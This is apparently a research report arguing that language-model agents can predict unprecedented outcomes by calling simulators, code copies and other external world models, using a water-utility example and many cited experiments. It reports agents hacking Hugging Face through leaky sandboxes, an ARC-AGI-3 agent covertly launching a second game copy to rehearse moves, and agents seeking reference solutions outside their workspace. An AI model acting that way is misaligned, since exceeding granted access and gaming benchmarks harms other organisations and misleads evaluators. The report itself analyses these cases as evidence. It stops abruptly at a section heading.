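# Simulators, Code Execution and Search as External World Models for Language-Model Agents

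## The objection and the proposed answer

An external world model is a tool that an AI agent uses to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. The tool can be a physics engine, a spreadsheet, a wargame or a program that the agent writes for the task. These agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

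Some sceptics of AI risk argue that a language model cannot predict the results of an action nobody has taken before, and so cannot plan anything both unprecedented and dangerous. One reply is that the model can call a program, such as a simulator, to predict the results for it.

### Agents, world models and counterfactual simulation

In this report, an agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, defines an agent more broadly, as anything that has options to choose between and whose choices have consequences. That definition includes thermostats and people. On that account, freedom comes in degrees, and a language model with a command line has much more of it than a thermostat, which can only set the heating.

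Suppose an agent runs the pumps for a small town's water company. A main bursts, and the district around the hospital is about to lose its supply. The agent notices that it could feed the district by reversing the flow through an old pipe. That pipe has only ever carried water in one direction, so it is unclear whether the pressure at the hospital would hold or the pipe would split.

To answer, the agent needs a world model, meaning anything that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. Here the state s includes tank levels, valve positions and pressures, and the action a might be opening a valve or starting a pump. Given s and a, the world model returns the next state s′ or, if the outcome is uncertain, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). It can then use s′ and a second action to predict the state after that. A chain of such predictions is called a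 rollout. An agent is planning when it compares rollouts and picks the action sequence with the best predicted final state.

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of the world in their heads and try out alternatives in it before acting. The survey also reports a complaint from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, with no agreement on what such a model should contain. For that reason, the definition above is deliberately minimal and covers a brain, a neural network, a program and a column of figures.

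Counterfactual simulation is working out what would follow from an action that the agent has not taken, including one with no precedent. This takes more than spotting patterns in records. Suppose the water company's logs show that low pressure at the hospital goes with pumps running hard, simply because operators turn the pumps up whenever pressure falls. A model fitted to the logs alone could predict that starting a pump lowers the pressure. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the logs give P(low pressure | pump on), and the agent needs P(low pressure | do(pump on)), the probability if somebody reaches in and switches the pump on. The two can point in opposite directions. (Pearl keeps the word "counterfactual" for a further kind of question, about how the past would have gone had someone acted differently. The sceptics use it more loosely, to include actions still to come,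 and that looser sense is the one planning needs.)

A language model can learn from more than logs. Textbooks, for example, contain explicit statements that pumps raise pressure. But textbooks generally don't cover actions that nobody has tried before.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. To carry out a high-stakes plan that it cannot afford to get wrong on the first attempt, an agent must predict what its actions will lead to.
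2. If the plan has no precedent, the agent cannot copy the prediction from any record. It must get it by counterfactual simulation.
3. Language models cannot do counterfactual simulation.
4. A language-model agent has nothing to predict with except its language model.

Therefore language-model agents cannot carry out unprecedented high-stakes plans.

Nobody seems to have published the objection in exactly this form. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but the other three are easy to find. Much of the material appears in Sarah Constantin's April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. She argued that agency means reasoning causally and counterfactually about the consequences of one's actions. She doubted that research at the time was on course to produce such reasoning, or goals that would survive a change in the concepts a machine uses to describe the world. Unusually for a sceptic, she granted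 that a true artificial agent would be hard to align with human interests, but she was reassured because she thought nobody knew how to build one. Philosophers have also linked agency to counterfactuals without taking a view on AI risk, as Moruzzi does in *Climbing the Ladder*.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known holder of the view today. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models that learn from video and other sensory data. In January 2026, he said he could not imagine agentic systems without an ability to predict the consequences of their actions, since "that's what allows us to plan" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). This is premise 1. In support of premise 3, he told Gamble in an interview that language models are "completely incapable of doing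 this" (*AI for the Real World*). He has a commercial interest in these claims, as AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion for its alternative to language models, but he was making the argument before the company existed.

His wording has changed a little over time. While still at Meta, he told a Davos panel, the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, that everyone was talking about agentic AI and nobody knew how to do it. By April 2026 agents were in wide use, and he was complaining instead that almost none of them could predict the effects of their actions.

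In its crudest form, premise 3 is false. A chatbot can correctly say what happens when a glass falls off a table. The serious version concerns unfamiliar cases, where the evidence is mixed. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when a journey needed a detour, as though it had learned the journeys but not the map. It was trained only on taxi directions, so the result provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

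*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which agents tried to work out the rules of a small, hidden abstract machine. The machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a string of symbols, then accepts or rejects the string. Agents could ask whether the machine accepts a given string and whether a proposed description of the machine is right. They sometimes recovered the whole machine, and models trained to reason at length did markedly better than others. But performance fell sharply as the number of states grew, and the agents made recurring errors in choosing questions, combining the answers and forming hypotheses. Results on unfamiliar video games are similarly uneven.

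On the other side, according to The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, in a debate with LeCun, pointed to Olympiad problems that models solved even though the problems were not in their training data, and to signs of computational pathways for mathematics that no one had programmed. There is also a theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. None of this settles premise 3, but the reply about tools does not require settling it.

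### Unsafe, or incapable of strategy

LeCun draws two conclusions about danger from the same premise, and they need separate treatment because tools affect them in opposite ways.

One objection is that agents without foresight are unsafe because they are incompetent. Yann LeCun said in a lecture that acting without being able to predict the consequences is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). For example, an agent running a water system could open a valve, split a pipe and flood a hospital basement, even though nobody intended harm.

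The other is that such agents cannot be strategically dangerous. In the debate with Brown, LeCun argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. The worry is about an agent that pursues a harmful goal through a long series of steps, each of which must succeed, and on this view language models cannot do that.

An agent that cannot predict the results of its actions can be both prone to accidents and incapable of strategy. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and a long list of blunders by agents would support the first claim while doing little to support the second. A good simulator reduces the risk of accidents, since the agent can find out in advance that a pipe will split, and it increases the agent's capacity for strategy for the same reason. LeCun's own proposals are consistent with this. He wants fixed objectives and guardrails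 built into the smarter systems he expects in future, which will be able to plan, but he does not think present systems need them.

The largest incident of 2026 tests the distinction. In July, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but breaking into another company's systems takes a purposeful series of steps, which is hard to reconcile with agents that cannot plan at all. The best defence of the objection is that an attacker can usually try something, read the error message and try something else, with little need to foresee anything. But this defence concedes that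 premise 1 never covered the harm an agent can do by trial and error, so the objection applies only to plans that cannot be retried after a failed attempt.

### Calling something that simulates

The proposed answer is an argument against premise 4. Even if the network itself can't simulate anything, the agent is more than the network, and it can run programs, including simulators.

People often rely on external models too, and nobody concludes that an engineer is unable to plan because she uses a hydraulic model to compute the pressure in four hundred connected pipes. The experiment by Menaged and colleagues is a similar case. Classic algorithms for identifying hidden machines of this kind are much more robust and efficient than the language models. Those algorithms are ordinary computer programs, so an agent that knew one and could execute code would have no reason to do the inference unaided.

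LeCun told Gamble that language models do work well in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. This concession supports the proposed answer, since a simulator is code. If language models are competent at code, they should be able to write simulators that predict outcomes the models cannot predict themselves.

LeCun would presumably reply that the hard part comes before the coding. His example in the same interview is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but nobody can predict in which direction, so a useful model predicts the fall and ignores the direction. AMI Labs wants a network to learn which details to keep. An agent that writes a simulator has to make that choice itself, and it may need the common sense that LeCun says language models lack. The proposed answer seems to depend on whether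 using a simulator well takes less foresight than doing without one. It appears to, since suspecting that an old pipe might be weak is far easier than calculating the pressure inside it.

Constantin raises a different difficulty in *Rethinking AI*, an undated follow-up that withdrew the 2023 essay as written. She now expects the industry to build full minds sooner or later, but she still doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams hold enough information for an AI to invent things that work "on the first try". She was willing to bet, for instance, that no drug would enter clinical trials without laboratory tests on cells or tissue first, however good the software for predicting protein structures became. The same problem would face a human engineer with the same library, so it doesn't depend on how language models think. An agent might write a flawless hydraulic simulator and still not know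 how far the old pipe has corroded, because nobody has measured it.

### Tools that simulate, and search

The real system is the most faithful tool an agent might call. The water agent could open the valve for ten seconds at three in the morning and watch the gauge. Such a trial is often easy in software, since an agent can copy a program, run the change on the copy and delete it afterwards. It is riskier with pipes, and a ten-second trial may not show what would happen over ten hours. An agent cannot fully test an irreversible action on the real system without taking that action.

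The next option is to use an existing simulator, such as EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency that computes flows and pressures in a water network from a description of its pipes. Other people have already modeled the physics and may have found most of the bugs.

If no such program exists, the agent can write one, called a code world model. The water agent, for example, might write one to predict how rust loosened by a reversed flow would travel towards the hospital. The agent then has to rely on its own understanding of the process, and no earlier users will have caught mistakes in the program.

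A spreadsheet is the simplest of these world models, and people tend to forget that it is one. Suppose the hospital district has a tank of 600 cubic metres and uses 50 an hour, and the reversed pipe would bring in 30. The tank would lose 20 an hour and last 30 hours. If the inflow were 40, it would last 60 hours. This comparison is a counterfactual simulation done in two lines of arithmetic, and it may be enough to make the decision.

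Wargames are used to predict how people will behave, which the other methods handle worst. For example, if the company asks households to use less water, they might comply or they might fill their bathtubs. In a wargame, players take the roles of the people involved and respond to one another in turn. The players may be language models, in which case the prediction comes from much the same source described as unreliable in premise 3.

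Web search belongs in a separate class because it can supply facts for a simulation but can't run one. It can find the diameter of the pipe, the pump's specifications, or a download link for EPANET. It might also find a report from another town that reversed a main, but then the action has a precedent and premise 2 no longer applies. Where there is no precedent, no page gives the outcome, so an agent with search alone can't answer the objection.

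### What remains for the agent

Whichever tool it calls, an agent has five jobs left over, and the sections that follow test agents on each.

1. Choose what to model. The water agent has to realise that the strength of the pipe matters as well as the pressure at the hospital. A simulator that leaves out the thing that goes wrong will not predict it.
2. Supply the inputs. Every simulator needs numbers, and some of them will be out of date, missing or guesses.
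3. Check the model. A program can run without errors and be wrong about the world, and the agent should find this out before it relies on the output.
4. Decide when to run it. Simulating every keystroke would be absurd. The agent has to notice which actions warrant a rehearsal, and it has to notice beforehand.
5. Act on the result. An agent can get a correct warning from a simulator and open the valve anyway.

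A failure at any one of these five jobs can spoil the plan. If an agent did each job correctly nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, it would do all five correctly about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Over ten such decisions in a row, the figure falls to roughly half of one per cent. The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because an agent that is good at checking will catch some of its mistakes in the other four jobs. But it could also be too optimistic, if an agent that misunderstands a situation builds the same misunderstanding into both the simulator and the check.

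## Whether a model outside the network counts as the agent's own

A sceptic can accept that programs simulate well and still resist the proposed answer. If EPANET predicts that the hospital will keep its pressure, the sceptic can argue, the language model has only read the result, so the agent itself still has no foresight.

Whether the model is inside the network seems not to matter for questions about danger. The hospital keeps or loses its water depending on which valve opens, and the whole system determines which one does. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that run code as a pair, a language model that writes programs and an interpreter that executes them. In such an agent, the pair determines which valve opens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a capacity missing from a bare model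 may appear once a harness, the software around the model, gives it tools and memory.

### People plan with tools too

Some philosophers go further and argue that a tool can literally be part of a mind. The classic statement of this view is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to find the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen. By that standard, an agent is thinking when it runs a hydraulic model to see whether a plan works.

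One objection is that people always have their real mental abilities with them but can leave a calculator at home. Clark and Chalmers reply that the tool only has to be reliably available when needed. The objection matters in practice for planning, because an agent that depends on EPANET can no longer predict how a water network will behave if somebody uninstalls it. Whoever controls the tools therefore controls part of the agent's ability to plan. They have less control over an agent that can write its own simulator, since it needs only somewhere to run code.

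Adams and Aizawa raise the best-known objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of a mind because it is connected to one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but the pencil doesn't think. Adams and Aizawa may be right about the pencil, but the reply to the sceptics needs only the fact that the mathematician gets sums right with it that she would get wrong without it. The reply doesn't depend on the further claim that beliefs can be stored outside the head, which the philosopher Gertler separates from the claim about outside processing and considers more contentious.

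What makes something part of a mind can differ from what makes it useful for planning. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory partly because he automatically believes what he reads there, but an agent that automatically believed its simulator would plan badly.

A tool's location can also matter because it affects speed. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) reports that reading from a memory store takes about 100 microseconds inside an agent's own process and about 110 milliseconds over a network. Ten thousand lookups would therefore take about one second in the process and eighteen minutes over the network. That delay matters for a planner that has to compare thousands of rollouts, though faster hardware or a local copy of the tool can remove it.

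Language models that reason in writing already do some of their thinking outside their weights. One forum report reviewed benchmark results for models up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and concluded that they probably could not plan more than a trivial number of steps ahead, even in worlds with fairly simple states. Those models are long out of date, so the report's diagnosis is now more useful than its conclusion. A planner has to keep track of each predicted state, and the author thought it plausible that larger models could do this, inefficiently, by writing the states out as they reasoned. The likely bottleneck was whether a state could be written compactly. Prose can compactly describe the positions of three blocks on a table, but it is much less suited to the pressures in four hundred pipes, which a program can store easily.

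### What the general-agents theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem mentioned earlier. In the paper, a general agent is one that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, the agent sees the full state, and any state can be reached from any other.

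They define an agent as a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem applies to agents that satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far they fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

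P(success | this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | best possible agent).

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent is built or trained.

The proof shows how to infer the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose the pressure at the hospital holds 70 per cent of the time when the flow reverses, and an outsider wants to learn that number by offering the water agent a choice of two goals. Both involve reversing the flow twenty times, returning to the starting state after each attempt. The agent achieves the "low" goal if the pressure holds at most k times, and the "high" goal if it holds more than k times. It must commit to one goal with its first action.

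When k is 5, a good agent goes for the high goal, and when k is 18 it goes for the low one. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is 14, and 14/20 gives the answer, 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices only narrow the answer to a range. The outsider can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome, including actions that the agent has never taken. If P is the true probability and P̂ is her estimate, then

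|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.045. This bound shrinks as the agent gets better or handles deeper goals. If the pipe has a 1 per cent chance of splitting, the same agent's error can be as large as 0.015. That is bigger than the probability itself, so an agent that ignored the risk altogether could still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but a rare transition can make a high-stakes plan fail.

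The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probabilities. Even for agents with longer horizons, the proof shows that the policy contains information about these probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The requirement was looser in experiments than the theorem suggests. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the regret bound, but the recovered models still had low average errors.

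None of this refutes sceptics such as LeCun. They could accept the proof that general agents have world models, and conclude that language models are not general agents because they lack world models.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent no longer needs to see the full state, and it may choose its actions partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between the high and low goals, and the outsider would learn nothing from its choice.

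Cifuentes points out that the second extension is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it succeeds, with no penalty however long it takes. Adding a time penalty might make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the theorem to partly hidden worlds in a different way, but they assume that the world can be reset and probed again.

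That assumption fits poorly here, and so does the original one that every state can be reached from every other. A water company can repair a split main but can't bring back a patient who died while the water was off. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover plans with irreversible results, which are the ones the objection is about.

### Where the recovered model sits

The definition of an agent does not exclude tools. Suppose a language model reads the history and the goal, runs EPANET, reads the output and then opens a valve. From outside, the whole system is still a rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. If it satisfies the regret bound, it contains a world model, and some or all of that model may be in EPANET. The outsider with her high and low goals could not tell how much of the model is in EPANET and how much is in the network.

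This depends on treating the call to EPANET as part of the agent's thinking. The goals in the proof require the agent to commit with its first action, so if the call counts as an action in the world, an agent that starts by running a simulation fails. In that case, an agent that cannot choose well without EPANET does not satisfy the bound, and the theorem does not apply to it.

Whether running a simulation counts as thinking or as an action depends on whether the environment changes significantly while it runs. A two-second calculation while the tank is nearly full counts as thinking. If the simulation takes an hour and the tank is draining, running it is a decision with consequences and would have to be counted as an action in the theorem. Live web search can also bring in facts that were in neither the history nor the goal, in which case the system no longer fits the definition.

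With those qualifications, the theorem does not support the idea that a world model must be inside the network. Premise 4 fails if the system as a whole can predict well enough.

### The regress

The sceptic's best reply is that the simulator only moves the problem, because somebody still has to choose what to model. Even leaving out the colour of the old pipe means predicting that colour makes no difference. If choosing the variables takes a world model, the agent needs one before it can build one. The first would have to be the network itself, which according to premise 3 can't do the job. The same problem arises in framing the question and noticing that something is missing.

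Unfamiliar problems make this worse. The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues that matching a situation to familiar examples stops working when the best response can't be pieced together from responses the system already knows. An agent that chose its variables by imitating other hydraulic models might leave out whatever was new about this one.

An experiment in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a perfect simulator is not enough for reliable planning. The task was to stack three blocks with a simulated robot arm. The planner could use the simulator itself as its world model, so its predictions were always right, but it searched only among actions that a separate component had marked as feasible. When that component made mistakes, planning failed badly, especially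 when the planner could run only a few simulations.

But the regress only works if choosing what to simulate is as hard as simulating it, and choosing is usually easier. For example, suspecting that an old pipe is weak takes less knowledge than simulating the pipe. Each step back in the chain can require less knowledge than the one before, and the last may need only a general fact that appears many times in a language model's training data.

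In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information an optimal policy for a single reward function contains about the world. If nothing is known about the transition probabilities beforehand, the amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. A full description of the same world takes almost four million separate probabilities. An agent can therefore act well towards one goal without carrying a complete model, though finding the policy might require far more knowledge than the policy ends up containing.

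Khetarpal and colleagues also show how much a shortlist of actions can shorten a search. Suppose a plan needs one particular sequence of four actions, with 50 actions to choose from at each step. Random search would take about 6.25 million attempts on average. With a shortlist of five actions that includes the necessary ones, it would take 625. If the shortlist omits a necessary action, the search never succeeds.

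Their remedy is for the planner to occasionally try actions from outside the shortlist. They prove that if the planner adjusts how often it does this, a four-step plan needs at most about 30 times as many attempts as it would with the best fixed setting for each task. The planner can therefore recover from a bad shortlist without knowing in advance what is missing from it.

The researchers then had a language model write the shortlist and predict the results of the actions. With three blocks and four simulations per search, a language model that considered every action found no reward. With the model's shortlist, the arm finished in five steps on average, and with a perfect shortlist it finished in two. These averages cover only four runs, and the researchers had done some of the framing themselves by writing rules into the prompt, such as that a block can't be moved if something is on top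 of it.

The remedy can restore an action that the planner overlooked, but it can't add a variable that the simulator lacks, and this limit matters more for the objection. If nobody included corrosion, for example, the simulated pipe won't fail under any valve sequence the agent tries.

Feedback from the real system can help with that. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a standard method in which the agent plans several steps, carries out only the first, looks at the result and plans again. The water agent could open the valve briefly and compare the gauge with the simulator's prediction. If the pressure is lower than predicted, the agent can tell that the model is missing something, even without a better model to compare it with. Identifying corrosion as the cause takes more knowledge, but the agent can close the valve while it investigates. If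 even a brief trial would split the pipe, the agent would have to think of corrosion beforehand.

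## Using simulators that already exist

The most faithful simulator of a piece of software is a copy of it, because the copy contains the same instructions as the original.

### Running a copy of the program

Suppose a scheduling program controls the water company's pumps and doesn't allow backward flow through the old pipe. To edit the program, the agent first copies it and yesterday's data into a sandbox that has no connection to the real pumps. It makes the edit there, runs the program, and reads the new schedule, any error messages, and the exit code, which is zero if the program finished normally. If the schedule starts a pump against a closed valve, the agent revises the edit and runs the program again. It changes the live program only after the copy has produced an acceptable schedule.

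An ordinary simulator approximates the real system's rules. The copy uses the rules themselves, so a prediction can only go wrong if the state or the action differs between the sandbox and the live system. This can happen in several ways:

- **Data.** Today's sensor file contains a blank reading, and yesterday's did not.
- **Configuration.** The live machine has an older version of some library.
- **Load.** A calculation that takes two seconds in an idle sandbox takes two minutes when every sensor reports at once.
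- **Users.** An operator overrides the schedule halfway through.

More careful copying fixes the first two. Load and users are harder, because the agent has to predict them before it can reproduce them.

The objection mostly fails for software that an agent can copy and run, because the copy will run the edit whether or not anyone has tried it before.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how much models improve when they can run and revise their code. Each model had five attempts at each of 17 programming tasks in structural mechanics. In one condition, the model had to write the whole program in a single reply. In another, a simple harness let it run code in a fresh sandbox and revise it, and accepted a submission only if the latest run had ended with exit code zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the 15 models at writing programs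 in a single reply, improved from 32.9 to 65.9 per cent correct with the harness. On one task, simulating the motion of an elastic bar, it failed all five attempts without the harness and succeeded in all five with it.

Not every model became more reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose from 70.6 to 80.6 per cent, but its chance of succeeding all three times stayed at about 38 per cent. An exit code of zero shows only that the program finished.

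### A second copy of the game

Agents have sometimes looked for a copy of their environment to experiment on when nobody wanted them to. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which every move counts towards the score. In the development set-up, an agent could start a second copy of the game, try moves there without affecting its score, and then play only the good ones in the scored copy.

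Rodionov audited old runs and found that one agent using GPT-5.4 appeared to have started a second game this way. Rodionov discarded the old results and changed the development set-up to prevent this, as the benchmark's competition mode already did. Agents with simpler designs and fewer constraints were more likely to exploit such gaps. Hamdi and colleagues had a similar problem in preliminary runs, when agents searched for the reference solutions outside their workspace.

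One apparent case is thin evidence, but if Rodionov's reading is right, the agent noticed, apparently without being told to look, that moves counted against it and that a perfect simulator was available. That is the fourth of the five jobs, deciding when to simulate. It was cheating here because the benchmark is meant to test how efficiently an agent learns a new game, but software engineers routinely do much the same thing with test environments.

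### From a scene to a simulation

Nobody can copy a physical system such as a water main, so the usual substitute is a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide by advancing time in small steps. Many of the experiments below use MuJoCo, an engine common in robotics research.

Using an engine takes four stages. First, the agent, or software working for it, describes which objects are in the scene and where they are. It then sets the objects' shapes, masses, friction and stiffness. Next, the engine runs the simulation. Finally, something has to turn the output into a form that a language model can use. The raw output is a trace, a record of every object's state at every step. If each state consists of three numbers for position and three for velocity, simulating five objects for ten seconds at 200 steps a second produces 60,000 numbers.

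The engine carries out only the third of the four stages. Most of the failures below come from the other three, or from choosing the wrong thing to simulate.

Mind's Eye, from 2022, was an early system of this kind. According to *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), Mind's Eye turned a physics question into simulation code, ran the code once in MuJoCo and added the result to the language model's prompt. The questions covered six kinds of scene, such as free fall and inclined planes. The method answered them significantly better than prompting with worked examples did, but it did not have to choose an action.

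*SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) asked language models to choose a height and a horizontal speed for throwing a ball so that its third bounce landed within 1 metre of a mark 50 metres away. The model proposed two numbers, received the simulated result, wrote a critique of its own reasoning and tried again, up to five times. With two worked examples in the prompt, simulation cut the average miss of Google's PaLM-2 from 22 to 15 metres on flat ground, and that of GPT-3.5 from 40 to 29 metres on wavy ground. Without the examples, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the simulator than without it.

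The same researchers also tried a realistic pool simulator, in which a shot has five settings. PaLM-2 potted the ball 2.0 per cent of the time with simulation and 1.4 per cent without, while random shots succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time.

These models are long obsolete, but a better engine would not have fixed their inability to work out what to change when the results showed a miss. The bouncing-ball task has only two unknowns, so an agent that can write code could use a short program to try 100 heights with 100 speeds and pick the best combination, instead of guessing one throw at a time.

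### Planning with a robot arm

In *SIMPACT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built the whole pipeline for a real robot arm. Their planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images. Much as LeCun might, they attribute its weakness in physical tasks to learning from static images and text, which don't show what actions cause.

The system starts from a single photograph with depth measurements. Separate neural networks identify the objects and reconstruct their shapes. The language model then chooses a simulation engine (there are different ones for rigid objects, rope and dough) and guesses the objects' physical properties from the photograph. It proposes ten action sequences, and the engine simulates each one. After seeing images and coordinates from the simulations, the model writes an improved sequence, and it can do this up to three times. When the model judges that a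 simulated attempt has succeeded, the robot arm carries out that sequence without further feedback. Building the simulation and planning take a little over six minutes on average.

Liu and colleagues ran ten trials of each of seven tasks. They also tested three existing robot-control methods and a version in which the model had to evaluate its proposals by reasoning alone.

| Task | Full system | Same model, no rollouts | Best existing method |
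|---|---|---|---|
| Push a carton without toppling it | 8/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Stack two bowls | 6/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Tip a box upright against another | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Bend a rope into a U | 9/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Squeeze dough into a square | 8/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Push a bottle around an obstacle | 8/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Sweep coffee beans into a box | 7/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

The system succeeded in 50 of 70 total trials with rollouts and 10 of 70 without. Both conditions used the same language model, so this is close to a direct test of the proposed answer. Premise 3 was roughly right about the model on these tasks, but the agent could still plan with rollouts. In the carton task, for example, a simulated push near the top knocked the carton over, so the system pushed lower down. A newer model might do better without rollouts, but that would not support the sceptics' argument.

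The language model still mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the model's initial proposals with five times as many random movements, the system succeeded in only 3 of 70 trials. This fits what Khetarpal and colleagues found about bad shortlists of actions.

Raising the number of proposals from 10 to 20 cut success at stacking bowls from six out of ten trials to two, probably because the model had too much to read.

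Liu and colleagues also compared simulation with reality for 100 action sequences across five of the tasks. The two agreed on success or failure in 89 cases. In the other 11, the sequence worked in simulation but failed on the real robot. The 89 per cent figure overstates how reliable the simulator is for planning, because it includes sequences that failed in both. A planner acts only on simulated successes, and more than 11 per cent of those failed in reality. Mismatches were most common with the dough (4 cases in 20) and the tipped box (3 in 20). Both tasks seem especially sensitive to contact and to the physical properties that the model had estimated.

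### Running experiments in the engine

*PhysMent* lets the model decide when to simulate and what to observe, whereas SIMPACT's harness controls both. Chan and colleagues tested seven models on 105 MuJoCo scenes, with 26 tools for actions such as pushing objects, advancing time and taking measurements. The model might have to find out which of two spheres is hollow by rolling them, or measure how slippery a ramp is. It has a fixed number of rounds to call tools and submit an answer.

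Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, scoring 66.7 per cent with 20 rounds and 29.5 per cent with five. GPT-5.5 scored about 50 per cent regardless of the number of rounds. The strict automatic marking rejected some correct answers over wording or rounding. Chan and colleagues compare models and budgets but do not test the same model with and without an engine, so the scores measure how well the models run experiments rather than how much the engine helps them.

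Models had more trouble with the procedure than with the physics. GPT-5.5 scored 36.7 per cent on problems that needed only one physical concept but more than three steps, with later steps depending on earlier observations, and no other model exceeded 25 per cent. It scored 66.7 per cent on problems that needed several concepts and just as many steps.

Some models stopped experimenting early and calculated an answer instead. One scene required tilting a ramp until a block began to slide, which gives the coefficient of static friction. DeepSeek R1 calculated an angle from the block's starting coordinates without tilting the ramp. In another scene, Qwen 3.5 had to time a pendulum with a period of almost three seconds. It failed to set the pendulum swinging, ran the simulation for a tenth of a second, detected no movement and used the textbook formula. The formula happened to give an acceptable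 answer, but an agent with an unprecedented plan may have no formula to use.

### Reading the trace

Even a well-chosen simulation is of little use if the language model can't interpret its output. Memery and Subr (2026) address this in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* by converting traces into lists of events. Short programs scan the numbers in a trace for events such as two balls colliding or a ball rebounding from a cushion. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that label similar traces similarly and don't duplicate programs already kept.

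They tested 12 such labels in each of three simulated environments and allowed models up to ten attempts per puzzle. Both conditions used the same engine. In the baseline condition, the model received images of its earlier attempts. In the other, it received the first image and a list of labelled events.

On pool shots, the open model Qwen-3.6 27B succeeded 49 per cent of the time with images and about 87 per cent with the event lists. A model with only 2 billion parameters reached about 70 per cent with the event lists, so on these puzzles, replacing images with event lists helped more than using a much larger model.

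The gain was smaller in PHYRE, where the player places a ball so that two other objects end up touching. The larger model's success rate rose from 13 to about 22 per cent, and adding labels beyond about ten made little difference. An event list describes what went wrong with the last attempt, but the model still has to work out where to put the ball next.

Memery and Subr also show that a standard optimisation algorithm can do that search instead of the model. The model writes the goal as a small scoring program, such as one that rewards potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion. The algorithm then tries up to 1,000 shots in the simulator and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scoring program, which gives partial credit, led to more successful shots than a pass-or-fail score did.

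### A wrong friction coefficient

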